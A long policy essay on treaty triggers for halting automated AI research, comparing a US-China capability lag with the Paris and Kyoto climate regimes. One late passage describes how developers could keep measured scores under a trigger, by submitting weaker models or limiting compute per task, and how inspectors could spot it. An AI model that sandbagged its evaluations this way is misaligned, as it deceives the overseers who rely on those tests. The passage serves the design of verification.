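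A higher threshold and a grace period have different effects if progress speeds up. If the doubling time falls to 1.8 months, a state whose threshold was quadrupled from 100 hours would still have to stop at 400 hours, though it would get there sooner, while a state with a 7.2-month grace period could reach 1,600 hours before it had to stop. If drafters make a concession on a duty to stop, they should therefore write it as a level of capability and never as a length of time.

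### Reporting and inspection

A duty to report or admit inspectors doesn't stop the leading state's models from improving. In the example, they reach about 385 hours by month 7, when the following state's models reach 100. If the following state's inspection threshold is quadrupled, it admits its first inspectors in month 14.2, when its models reach 400 hours and the leader's reach about 1,540. The leader's figure remains almost four times the following state's, whichever threshold the drafters choose.

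Inspections cause some delay. If they lengthened the leader's doubling time from 3.6 to 4 months while the following state was not inspected, the leader would lose about three weeks of its seven-month lead by month 7. That loss matters, but governments could bargain over it, for example by agreeing that inspectors would work mostly from automatic records of computer use.

Drafters can therefore allow more differences here. A state that has never regulated AI could have an extra six months to train inspectors, or a simpler reporting form, without changing the order. But inspectors have to arrive before the models reach the level at which work must stop, or nobody will know when they reach it. If the common limit is 100 hours, inspections could start at 25 hours in the leading state and 50 in the following one, but starting them at 200 would be too late.

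Giving the two states different kinds of duty is risky. An agreement might require the leader to stop but the following state only to admit inspectors, because its models are weaker. Under inspection, the following state would still reach about 260 hours after one year and 2,600 after two, at the same rates. The lighter duty is safe only until the following state reaches the leader's threshold, so the agreement would have to say that the duty to stop applies from then on.

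### How far behind China is

Seven months is also close to the best current estimate of the American lead over China. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI also said the gap was widening, but The Decoder suspects the centre of a political agenda and points to independent measurements in which the gap had stayed roughly constant.

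Comparisons of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones give shorter lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag for 2026 at four months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, only 93 days behind on 3 December. These lags only approximate the gap between the United States and China, because some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November of a longer lag, of up to nine months.

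Some of the most quoted figures for the AI gap between the US and China are percentages, which nobody can convert into months. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% in April. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record, although the April figure was lower.

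Such a gap can appear as soon as the test changes. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, added harder software engineering and scientific research tasks to its index at the end of October. 祁 (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the new version and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The Kimi model fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one.

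The lag also depends on the skill. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the best American models in mathematics, according to The Decoder. In a joint British and American evaluation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks. A trigger for research automation should use the lag on research tasks, but nobody has published that figure. The new Artificial Analysis tasks are closer to research than the old ones, and results on them support a longer estimate. Seven months is therefore a sensible central estimate, with a plausible range of three to nine.

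| Chinese lag | Must stop with the same threshold | With a doubled threshold | With a quadrupled threshold | Chinese threshold that would stop both on the same day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Month 3 | Month 6.6 | Month 10.2 | 56 hours |
| 7 months | Month 7 | Month 10.6 | Month 14.2 | 26 hours |
| 9 months | Month 9 | Month 12.6 | Month 16.2 | 18 hours |

With a quadrupled threshold, China finishes at four times the American level whether it started three months behind or nine; the lag changes only the dates. The outcome in the last column depends on estimating the lag correctly. If the drafters assumed seven months and gave China a threshold of 26 hours, but the true lag was three months, China would have to stop four months before the United States. If the true lag was nine months, it would stop two months after. Drafters who want both states to stop together should avoid estimating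 the lag and have every party's duty begin when the first developer anywhere reaches the milestone.

### Where the calculation could go wrong

The formula assumes that both states progress at the same rate, which is unlikely. American companies have far more computing power. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. American restrictions may slow Chinese developers further. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

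If that halved the following state's rate of progress, so that its time horizons doubled every 7.2 months, it would reach the common threshold in month 14 instead of month 7. A threshold four times as high would not bind it until month 28. The following state would still end at 400 hours, but the leader would have much more time to react.

Automation could have the opposite effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. A following state with a higher threshold could still use automated research after the leader had stopped. If this halved the follower's doubling time from month 7, the follower would reach 400 hours in month 10.6 instead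 of 14.2.

Copying makes the lag depend on what the leader does. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of training domestic models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation. Distillation helps a developer catch up with an existing model but helps much less in surpassing it.

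For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, staff and data from what they get through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If much of China's progress depends on American models, China might approach a halted leader on schedule and then slow sharply. The common threshold would then bind China at about month 7, but the doubled and quadrupled thresholds would take longer to reach than the table shows. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on American models, so a leading state would be unwise to rely on such a slowdown.

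Secret models in either state are a problem because the published lags compare only models that outsiders can use. Suppose the leading developer's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one. A trigger that tests only public models would start three months late, when the internal model had already reached about 178 hours. The true lag between the states would also be ten months instead of seven, unless the following state had a hidden model too.

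Access to a company doesn't fully solve this if the company controls what inspectors may publish. METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A rival government is unlikely to accept a halt on those terms, but it might if its own experts could see the evidence in confidence.

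The time horizon is also imprecise for fine distinctions between states. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on its older set of tasks, and the highest measurement of a public model on the newer set is so far 27 hours. A threshold of 100 hours would need tests that don't yet exist. METR put GPT-5, a 2025 model, at about two hours and 17 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from roughly one hour to almost four and a half. An error that large could span the difference between a common threshold and a doubled one, so two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a state had reached either.

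## Letting each state set its own trigger

Governments that can't agree on each other's numbers could let each state choose its own. The Paris Agreement does this for emissions, and AI companies already choose which capabilities would require them to add safeguards or stop work. Nearly every state joined Paris on these terms. But many of the pledges have been late, hard to compare and too small, and an AI trigger with the same faults might never activate.

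### The steps of the Paris cycle

Each party must submit a new pledge to the United Nations every five years and pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it. These duties are binding but procedural, so a state that files its pledge and tries to carry it out but misses it has not broken the agreement.

Under Article 4, each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition". Lawyers usually read "will" as an expectation, weaker than the "shall" that treaties use for obligations. The International Court of Justice held in 2025 that these two standards still limit what a state may choose. However, no body under the Paris Agreement can reject a pledge for falling short of them.

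The United States nearly stayed out of the Paris Agreement because of one verb. The final text of 12 December 2015 said that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by adopting absolute emission targets for their whole economies. American lawyers saw that this would make having such a target a binding duty, and President Obama would probably have had to submit an agreement containing that duty to the Senate. Secretary of State John Kerry told the French hosts that the United States could not accept it. After a long delay, a UN official read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement minutes later. Article 4 only encourages developing countries to move towards similar targets over time.

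All parties follow the same reporting rules, with some flexibility for states with weaker administrations. Every two years each state reports its emissions and its progress, a team of experts reviews the report, and other governments can then ask questions. Developing countries that lack the capacity can report in less detail, for example on three greenhouse gases instead of seven. A state decides for itself whether it needs this flexibility. It must say what prevents full reporting and estimate when it will solve the problem, but the experts may not question its decision. The least developed countries and small island states can report when they choose.

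The first of these reports were due by the end of 2024. Almost two years later, 140 parties had submitted one and experts had completed 112 reviews. These figures come from UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a declaration that the parties discussed in November but never adopted.

The parties must also carry out a "global stocktake" of their collective progress every five years, starting in 2023, to inform their next pledges. It covers only the total, so it can show that the world is doing too little but not which states are responsible. A compliance committee of 12 experts deals with individual states, but it has to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can open a case when a state fails to file a pledge or a compulsory report, and it can help that state draw up a plan. It can't penalise anyone or rule on whether a pledge is high enough.

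### How much of this was new

Two recent works argue that governments had been working around the old lists for years before Paris, which many accounts treat as a clean break with Kyoto. *Politicization Conflicts in Global Climate Governance* (2025) points out that Kyoto's targets were largely national choices too. After long negotiations, delegates from the industrialised states wrote their numbers on paper and handed them to the secretariat, which compiled them without further discussion.

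*Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* (2023) finds a similar pattern in the exceptions that states won. After the parties recognised Turkey's "special circumstances", Turkey argued for a general clause for such cases and, at the Paris conference, asked to be consulted as a negotiating group of its own. Kyoto's individual targets had a similar effect. If Norway and Canada could each have a target that suited them, it was hard to explain why Singapore and Botswana should have the same duties as each other.

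Iceland's exception is the most useful for anyone drafting an AI agreement. Iceland argued that its economy was so small that a single new factory could make it miss its target. It proposed excluding emissions from any project that began after 1990 and added more than 5% to a state's emissions, provided the state had produced less than 0.05% of the industrialised states' total in 1990. Other governments worried that heavy industry would move to Iceland. They accepted the proposal in 2001 but capped the excluded emissions at an average of 1.6 million tonnes a year, and only Iceland and Monaco asked to use the clause. The exception stayed small with a numerical test and a cap, while Turkey's exception, which had neither, was used to argue for more exceptions.

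The case for gradual change is convincing about where the numbers came from, but less convincing about what happened to them afterwards. Kyoto turned each state's choice into a legal limit, in the same units and over the same five years. *Multi-layered differentiation* itself concedes that anyone could establish fairly precisely whether Canada or Croatia had met its Kyoto commitment, whereas the adequacy of a Paris pledge is a matter of political argument.

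### What states have pledged

In October 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compared the pledges with the cuts needed to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 after a temporary overshoot. By 2035, the world would have to emit 45% less than in 2025. Fully implementing the pledges would cut emissions by only 11–15%, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog's reprint of UNEP's summary, shows that the shortfall in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes even if states also met the targets they had made conditional on outside support. Total emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes.

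A separate UN count of 154 pledges is bleaker. The pledges would cut emissions 6% by 2035, a tenth of what scientists consider necessary, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. The two reports use different base years, and the second no longer includes the United States, which has left the agreement.

If states met their pledges in full, the world would still warm by about 2.6°C this century, and current policies would lead to 2.8°C (Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026)). A year earlier, UNEP's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had put warming under full pledges at 2.3–2.5°C, with the American pledge still included. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) also projects 2.6°C under the 2030 and 2035 targets and finds that the latest round of pledges did not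 lower that projection.

These figures are still much lower than the 4°C or more that some projections gave before Paris. The draft declaration for Antalya presented the difference as proof that the agreement was working. Paris probably accounts for some of the difference, but solar and wind power also became far cheaper than forecasters expected, and nobody can observe what states would have done without the agreement.

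States were also slow to file their pledges for 2035. Dunne (2025) found in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* that only 13 of 195 parties had published theirs by the deadline of 10 February 2025. The table adds UNDP's count for the end of that year and the number in the Antalya draft. Its last column shows how much AI time horizons would grow over the same delay at METR's rate.

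| Date | Parties with a new pledge | Growth in AI time horizons since the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (deadline) | 13 | – |
| 30 September 2025 | Fewer than a third | 4 times |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 | 8 times |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 | 60 times |

A climate pledge filed ten months late can still shape policy for 2035, but if a state took ten months to declare its AI trigger, its developers could have passed any sensible level in the meantime. An AI agreement would therefore need a default trigger that applies to every state from the first day until that state files a stricter one.

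China filed almost nine months after the deadline. It promised to cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035 and to "strive to do better". It also promised to get 30% of its energy from non-fossil sources, according to IGSD's *A First Look at China's 2035 NDC* (2025). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) notes that the emissions target was China's first for an absolute cut, so it was an advance on earlier promises that let total emissions rise.

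The target has two weaknesses that an AI trigger could easily share. Eco-Business' *Q&A*, a reprint of the same article, notes that China did not specify the year or level of the peak. A higher peak would make the target easier to meet, since a 10% cut would leave emissions at 12.6 billion tonnes if they peaked at 14 billion, but at 13.5 billion if they peaked at 15 billion. The target is also so modest that China would probably meet it with existing policies, according to Climate Action Tracker's *China* (2025), which adds that the target should count as a floor for Chinese ambition and not a ceiling.

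### Whether review makes pledges stronger

Negotiators expected governments to promise more and do more if others would examine their pledges. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested this with 195 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played a game in groups of five for real money.

Each player had five black poker chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red ones worth €1 each. Every chip a player gave up earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group gave up 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 lowered the chance of this loss by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100. A group had only 25 black chips, so it couldn't reduce the chance of loss without also giving up red ones.

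Past 50 chips, giving up a red chip cost its owner €1 but was worth only €0.45 to them (€0.05 directly, plus 2% of the €20 at stake). It was worth €2.25 to the five players together. The group therefore did best if everyone gave all their chips, but each player did better by keeping chips and hoping the others gave theirs.

The players first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then announced a pledge, after which they contributed chips in two rounds, seeing each other's contributions after the first. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, the players also graded one another from 1 to 6, as German schools do. Depending on the version, they did this after the pledges, between the two rounds or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's winnings.

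In every version, the average pledge was below the target and the average contribution was below the pledge. Review raised targets and pledges but had much less effect on contributions. The largest difference came from grading at the end, which had contributions 19% higher than without review and an average risk of the €20 loss of 62% instead of 84%. With ten groups in each of these two versions, that result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.112). The other two kinds of review also made no significant difference to contributions.

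High pledges did not reliably predict high contributions. Six of the 39 groups gave 50 chips or fewer, which made the loss certain, yet these groups had pledged about 75 on average. Players who pledged little nearly always gave little, but so did some who pledged a lot. In the 11 most successful groups, each player gave almost 13 chips in the first round, compared with about six in the groups that failed. When one or two players gave very little at the start, others cut their own contributions in the second round.

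Governments are in a harder position than students who can see exactly what everyone has given. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that states expressed their Paris pledges in different terms, such as total emissions, emissions per unit of output or cuts from a forecast, which makes it hard to tell whether similar states are making similar efforts. They also note that the temptation to leave the work to others generally grows with the number of players. They found no sign that review does harm and recommend combining it with other measures.

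States could make their pledges depend on each other. In the model in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018), each party chooses its own contribution, but the pledges take effect only if the parties accept the whole set. Because the others might refuse, each party takes some account of their interests. How much account it takes varies from one pledge to the next, so the result still isn't efficient. A simplified version did improve results in a laboratory test, because cooperative players could learn whether others would cooperate before risking anything. The Paris Agreement has no such step, so a pledge stands whatever the other states have filed.

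### The dispute over comparable pledges

The parties had a chance to make pledges easier to compare at their conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes the talks for Third World Network, an organisation sympathetic to developing countries. The European Union, Britain, Canada and others wanted guidance that would make future pledges quantifiable and comparable, with the same rules for developed and developing countries. Small island states and the least developed countries supported them.

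China, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries bloc, replied that states should determine the content of their own pledges and that comparing them would be "intrusive". India and the African and Arab groups also opposed new guidance. Egypt argued that a state could meet the most complicated requirements and "still have no ambition". That is true, but without a common format it is much harder to show that a pledge is weak. The parties had already postponed the subject in 2024, and they postponed it again until 2027.

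The conference also ended without its planned political declaration, the Antalya Pact. The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the text in the final hours because it had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union. They report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak provisions on finance, but not with the fossil fuel wording the Europeans wanted.

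Das (2026) notes in *COP31 ends with no major deal* that finance and equity also divided the conference. But disagreement about which states belonged in which group did not cause the pact to fail. Some small island and least developed countries sided with Europe on fossil fuels, while others from the same groups opposed it. Dropping the annexes removed one cause of deadlock, but states could still block each other over what everyone should do.

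### Companies that already set their own thresholds

AI companies adopted a form of pledge and review at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, each promised to choose and publish its own thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They had until a summit in Paris in February 2025 to publish the thresholds, and several missed the deadline.

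The table compares thresholds for AI research from the frameworks that three companies had in force in spring 2025.

| Company | What the model must be able to do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Anthropic's own staff |
| Google DeepMind | Speed up AI progress substantially, for example to double its earlier rate | Progress in 2020–2024 |
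| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | Produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time, for several months | OpenAI's pace in 2024 |

A model could cross any one of these thresholds without crossing the others. If a company's progress depends mainly on how many experiments its computers can run, a model might do everything a junior researcher does without doubling the rate of progress. Progress could also double while the model still needed a person's help with every project. So outsiders can't tell from the published wording which company would have to act first.

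The thresholds can also move. The OpenAI framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and keeps its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's. The clause is understandable, because a company that holds back alone would lose business. But if several governments adopted a similar clause, one state relaxing its requirements could allow all the others to do the same.

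The newest international text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, adds little. It has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The climate convention has many similar phrases, such as "if feasible", and *Multi-layered differentiation* describes how they let each state argue for its own exception.

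Governments would have a stronger reason than companies or climate negotiators to choose weak commitments. A weak climate pledge mostly saves a state money, but a weak trigger for stopping AI research would also let the state overtake its rivals. If the United States set its trigger at 100 hours and China chose 200, American officials would have good reason to raise theirs to 400, so neither government could safely choose first.

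The acceptance step in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* would help here. Each state could propose its trigger confidentially, and none would take effect until all states had accepted the full set. If China proposed 200 hours, the United States could refuse without being bound by its own proposal of 100 hours. Two rivals would probably refuse any set in which their triggers differed much, so if the trigger created a duty to stop, they would end up negotiating something close to a common limit.

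### What a comparable trigger would have to state

Letting states set their own triggers is more promising for lesser duties such as reporting, or for states that want to be stricter than the common rule. The triggers would still need a common format, which the Paris parties have failed to agree on. The table contrasts wording that a government might prefer with wording that others could check.

| Item | Hard to compare | Comparable |
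|---|---|---|
| Measure | "Substantial automation of research" | 50% success on a named set of research tasks |
| Level | "Five times our current pace" | 100 hours |
| Models covered | "Released models" | Every model, including those for internal use |
| Test conditions | "Industry practice" | Agreed software tools and a fixed computing budget for each task |
| Testing | "Regular self-assessment" | An international team, every month |
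| Developers covered | "National companies" | Any developer with its ownership, staff or computers in the state |
| Duty | "Appropriate measures" | Inspectors have access within seven days |
| Changes | "Subject to review" | Stricter at once; looser only if the other parties agree |

Leaving out even one of these items can change a trigger a great deal. The next table shows how much by converting several triggers to a single scale, the 50% time horizon of a developer's best model, released or internal. It assumes that time horizons double every 3.6 months, that they are a fifth as long at 80% success as at 50%, and that a developer's best internal model is three months ahead of its best released one.

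| Declared trigger | Actual level when it activates | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours at 50% success, all models, constant testing | 100 hours | None |
| The same, tested monthly | Up to 121 hours | Up to 1 month |
| The same, but for released models only | 178 hours | 3 months |
| 40 hours at 80% success, all models, constant testing | 200 hours | 3.6 months |
| 100 hours at 50% success, all models, tested yearly | Up to about 1,000 hours | Up to 12 months |

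The 40-hour trigger is twice as loose as the first one in the table, though it looks the strictest. If it also covered only released models and relied on yearly tests, the best model could reach about 3,600 hours before anyone had to act. A government could still say its threshold was lower than its rival's, and most newspapers would probably repeat the claim.

### Finding weak and movable triggers

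Reviewers should test AI triggers the way Climate Action Tracker tested China's target, by asking what would happen without the pledge. A duty to report at a level where companies already publish their results adds nothing, and neither does a duty to stop at a level that nobody will reach while the agreement lasts. At METR's rate, the best public models would go from today's 27 hours to 100 in about seven months, 1,000 in 19 months and 2,700 in two years, so a 3,000-hour trigger in a two-year agreement would probably never activate. Reviewers should publish an expected activation date for every trigger, because outsiders can judge a date much more easily than a number of hours.

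A movable trigger is harder to spot, since each change may have a plausible technical reason. One simple check is to divide the trigger by the time horizon of the state's best model every month. Suppose a state declares a trigger of 100 hours when its best model is at 25, a ratio of four. Six months later the model is at about 79 hours, so the ratio should have fallen to about 1.3. If the state has meanwhile raised its trigger to 320 hours, the ratio is still about four and the trigger is no closer to activating. When a state has good reasons to replace its tests, inspectors should run the old and new versions side by side for a few months, so that they notice if a harder set of tasks raises the trigger.

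A government could also keep its measured scores low without changing the trigger. Its developers might submit a weaker model for testing or give the model too little computing time for each task. Inspectors should be suspicious if scores level off just below the trigger while a developer's records show AI taking over more of the research. They could then demand a new test with more computing time, or treat the trigger as reached until the developer explains the discrepancy.

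Barrett and Dannenberg's results also bear on when to hold reviews. When players graded each other before anyone had contributed, they rewarded high pledges. When they graded between the two rounds, only actual contributions affected the grades. An AI agreement could give states some early conduct to judge by attaching a minor duty to a low milestone, such as admitting inspectors to one data centre when models reach 40 hours. A state that made excuses to avoid that duty would be unlikely to stop at 100 hours, and the others would know this almost five months in advance.

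States could then set many of their own triggers below a common ceiling. If every state had to stop at 100 hours, each could choose a level between, say, 30 and 50 hours at which its developers would start sending detailed reports. A state with few trained staff could begin with a shorter form, as the Paris Agreement allows, if it named the obstacle and gave a date for removing it. Reviewers should be free to question that date, which they cannot do under Paris, and the flexibility should end automatically once the state's developers reach 50 hours.

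## Keeping activity and members from leaving

A common ceiling stops dangerous research only in the states that accept it and stay in the agreement. Developers could move their work to a state with lighter duties, and a government could withdraw shortly before its duties begin. The Kyoto Protocol had both problems. Some polluting production probably moved to countries without targets, and Canada's withdrawal took effect two weeks before its target period ended.

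### Full compliance while world emissions rose

The Kyoto Protocol succeeded by its own rules. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) uses the final data for 2008–2012 to show that all 36 countries that took full part complied. Of these, 27 met their targets at home. The other nine (Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland) slightly exceeded their targets and complied by buying allowances or credits abroad. As a group, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their targets allowed.

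Little of that margin came from climate policy. Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion tonnes of it to the surplus allowances of the former communist states, and another 0.4 billion to the rules for counting forests and land use. The absence of the United States and Canada also helped, because including them would have reduced the margin by a billion tonnes. The countries would still have complied if they had lost only one of these three advantages. Unless governments had done more to compensate, they would have missed their joint target by about 0.2 billion tonnes a year without the first two, and by about 1.2 billion if the United States and Canada had also been included.

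Compliance also didn't measure emissions in countries without targets, where they were growing fastest. Global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about a third between 1995 and 2007. When Canada announced its withdrawal from Kyoto in 2011, its environment minister, Peter Kent, said the agreement had originally covered countries producing less than 30% of global emissions and now covered less than 13%, according to RFE/RL. Kent was defending an unpopular decision, but he was right that the covered share had shrunk.

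### Whether emissions fell or moved

*Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011), the best-known attempt to measure Kyoto's effect, compared 40 countries before and after 2002, when most states with targets ratified, using averages for 1997–2000 and 2004–2007. It measured both each country's own emissions and its carbon footprint, which adds the emissions from making its imports and subtracts those from making its exports. If a country's own emissions fall from 100 to 93 while the carbon in its net imports rises from 10 to 17, its footprint stays at 110.

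States chose whether to accept Kyoto targets, so comparing states with and without targets might only show that greener states ratified. The economists therefore used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which states would accept targets. States that joined the court were more likely to accept them, and joining a court that tries war crimes should not itself change emissions.

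Aichele and Felbermayr found that Kyoto had cut the committed countries' own emissions by about 7% but had not lowered their footprints. Imported emissions rose relative to domestic ones by 17 percentage points, or 14 in the version published a year later (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012). They concluded that Kyoto had "at best no effect" on world emissions.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The data end in 2007, a year before Kyoto's limits applied. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just before most of the ratifications, and its exports would have risen sharply without any climate treaty. China and India also did not join the court, so membership may partly be a proxy for slow economic growth, even though the study controls for output and population.

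Their next study, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015), avoids some of these problems by looking at trade between pairs of countries in 12 industries, which let them adjust for anything that changed a country's overall trade in a given year. They found that a country with a Kyoto target imported about 8% more carbon from countries without one than it otherwise would have. They found robust evidence of leakage in at least five of the industries, including basic metals and paper, but not in textiles or wood products. This is good evidence that some production moved, though it doesn't show that the movement cancelled out every cut at home.

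Other researchers doubt that there were cuts to cancel out. Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, found very little evidence that Kyoto reduced emissions in the major countries with targets. They built an artificial twin for each country from a weighted average of places without targets, choosing the weights so that the twin's emissions matched the real country's before Kyoto. If *Y*₁ is the real country's emissions after Kyoto, *Y*ⱼ the emissions of place *j* and *w*ⱼ its weight, the estimated effect is

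*Y*₁ − (*w*₂*Y*₂ + *w*₃*Y*₃ + … + *w*ₙ*Y*ₙ).

In their 2015 working paper, Almer and Winkler tested 15 Western countries and found no lasting, statistically significant effect in any of them. The result was the same whether they dated Kyoto's start from its adoption, ratification or entry into force. They argue that the earlier 7% was an illusion. Emissions were already rising much faster in developing countries than in industrialised ones before 1997, so comparing the two groups would show a gap even if Kyoto had done nothing. They therefore also built twins from American states, which had no targets but were much more similar to the countries that did.

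Their method can detect a large shock, such as the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland's emissions, but it can easily miss a cut of a few per cent in a single country among ordinary ups and downs. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a related method that treats the ratifying countries as a group, and found their emissions about 7% lower than they would have been without Kyoto. Small effects are easier to see in a group, so this result is compatible with finding no clear effect in individual countries. Climate Strategies reports a much larger difference, with emissions in the European Union and Japan at least 20% below what forecasters expected in 1997. Those forecasters did not foresee the 2008 financial crisis, so Kyoto can't explain the whole difference.

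Later research suggests that leakage usually offsets only part of an emissions cut. Economists express leakage as a rate, the increase in emissions elsewhere divided by the reduction at home. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, collected 25 modelling studies and found rates from −8% to 90%, with an average of 27%. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, a study of 49 countries from 2000 to 2020, estimated a median rate of about 3%. The average was higher, at 14%, because a few industries and small open economies leaked far more than the rest.

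If the states with targets produce a share *s* of world emissions and cut them by a fraction *c*, and the leakage rate is *L*, world emissions fall by

*s* × *c* × (1 − *L*).

With Kent's 30% for *s* and 7% for *c*, the fall is 2.1% without leakage and 1.5% with a leakage rate of 27%. Both are much smaller than a rise of a third. Kyoto's main weakness was therefore how few emissions it covered, and wider coverage would also have reduced leakage. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another ten percentage points of world emissions lowered the leakage rate by almost five percentage points. One study they reviewed found that leakage through trade would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the European Union's efforts.

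An average rate would be much less reassuring for AI. If one of ten leading developers moved to an exempt state, the rate would be only 10%, but that developer might well be the one taking the greatest risks, since it would have the strongest reason to move.

### States that refused to join or left

Kyoto's drafters tried to make sure that enough large emitters joined. According to the United Nations, the protocol could take effect only after 55 parties had ratified it, including Annex I states responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for 36% of those emissions and Russia for 17%, the Sun Journal reported.

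In *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (White House, 2001), President Bush objected that Kyoto exempted developing countries and would cause serious harm to the American economy. The Annex I states other than the United States had 64% of the emissions, or 47% without Russia. The treaty therefore needed Russia, which ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

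A similar rule would suit an AI agreement, because no state would have to stop until its main rivals did. But American companies own most of the world's advanced AI chips, so if the rule required only a share of computing power, the agreement could take effect without China. It would be safer to name the United States and China and require both to ratify. That would give each a veto, but neither would stop without the other anyway.

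Canada ratified Kyoto, but its emissions rose far above its target. A party could leave with a year's notice once the protocol had been in force for three years. Canada gave notice on 15 December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, according to UNFCCC (2014). Peter Kent, Canada's environment minister, said the treaty did not cover the United States or China "and therefore cannot work", as quoted in DW's *Quitting Kyoto* (2011). He also said that leaving saved Canada 14 billion dollars in penalties, The Independent reported. Kyoto had no fines, so the figure was the cost of buying enough credits abroad to comply.

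Compliance looked perfect partly because Canada, the country most likely to fail, had left. The same thing happened in Kyoto's second period. Japan and Russia refused new targets, and New Zealand set one under the convention instead, according to the Asia Pacific Energy Portal's *Doha amendment to the Kyoto Protocol*. The remaining countries had to cut emissions by 18% from 1990 levels and cut them by about 25%, Climate Home News reported.

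The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, even though a government that dislikes its pledge can miss it without penalty and so lacks the usual reason for leaving. It withdrew during President Trump's first term, and President Biden rejoined in February 2021 and promised to cut emissions by 50–52%, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Trump gave notice again on his return to office, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025).

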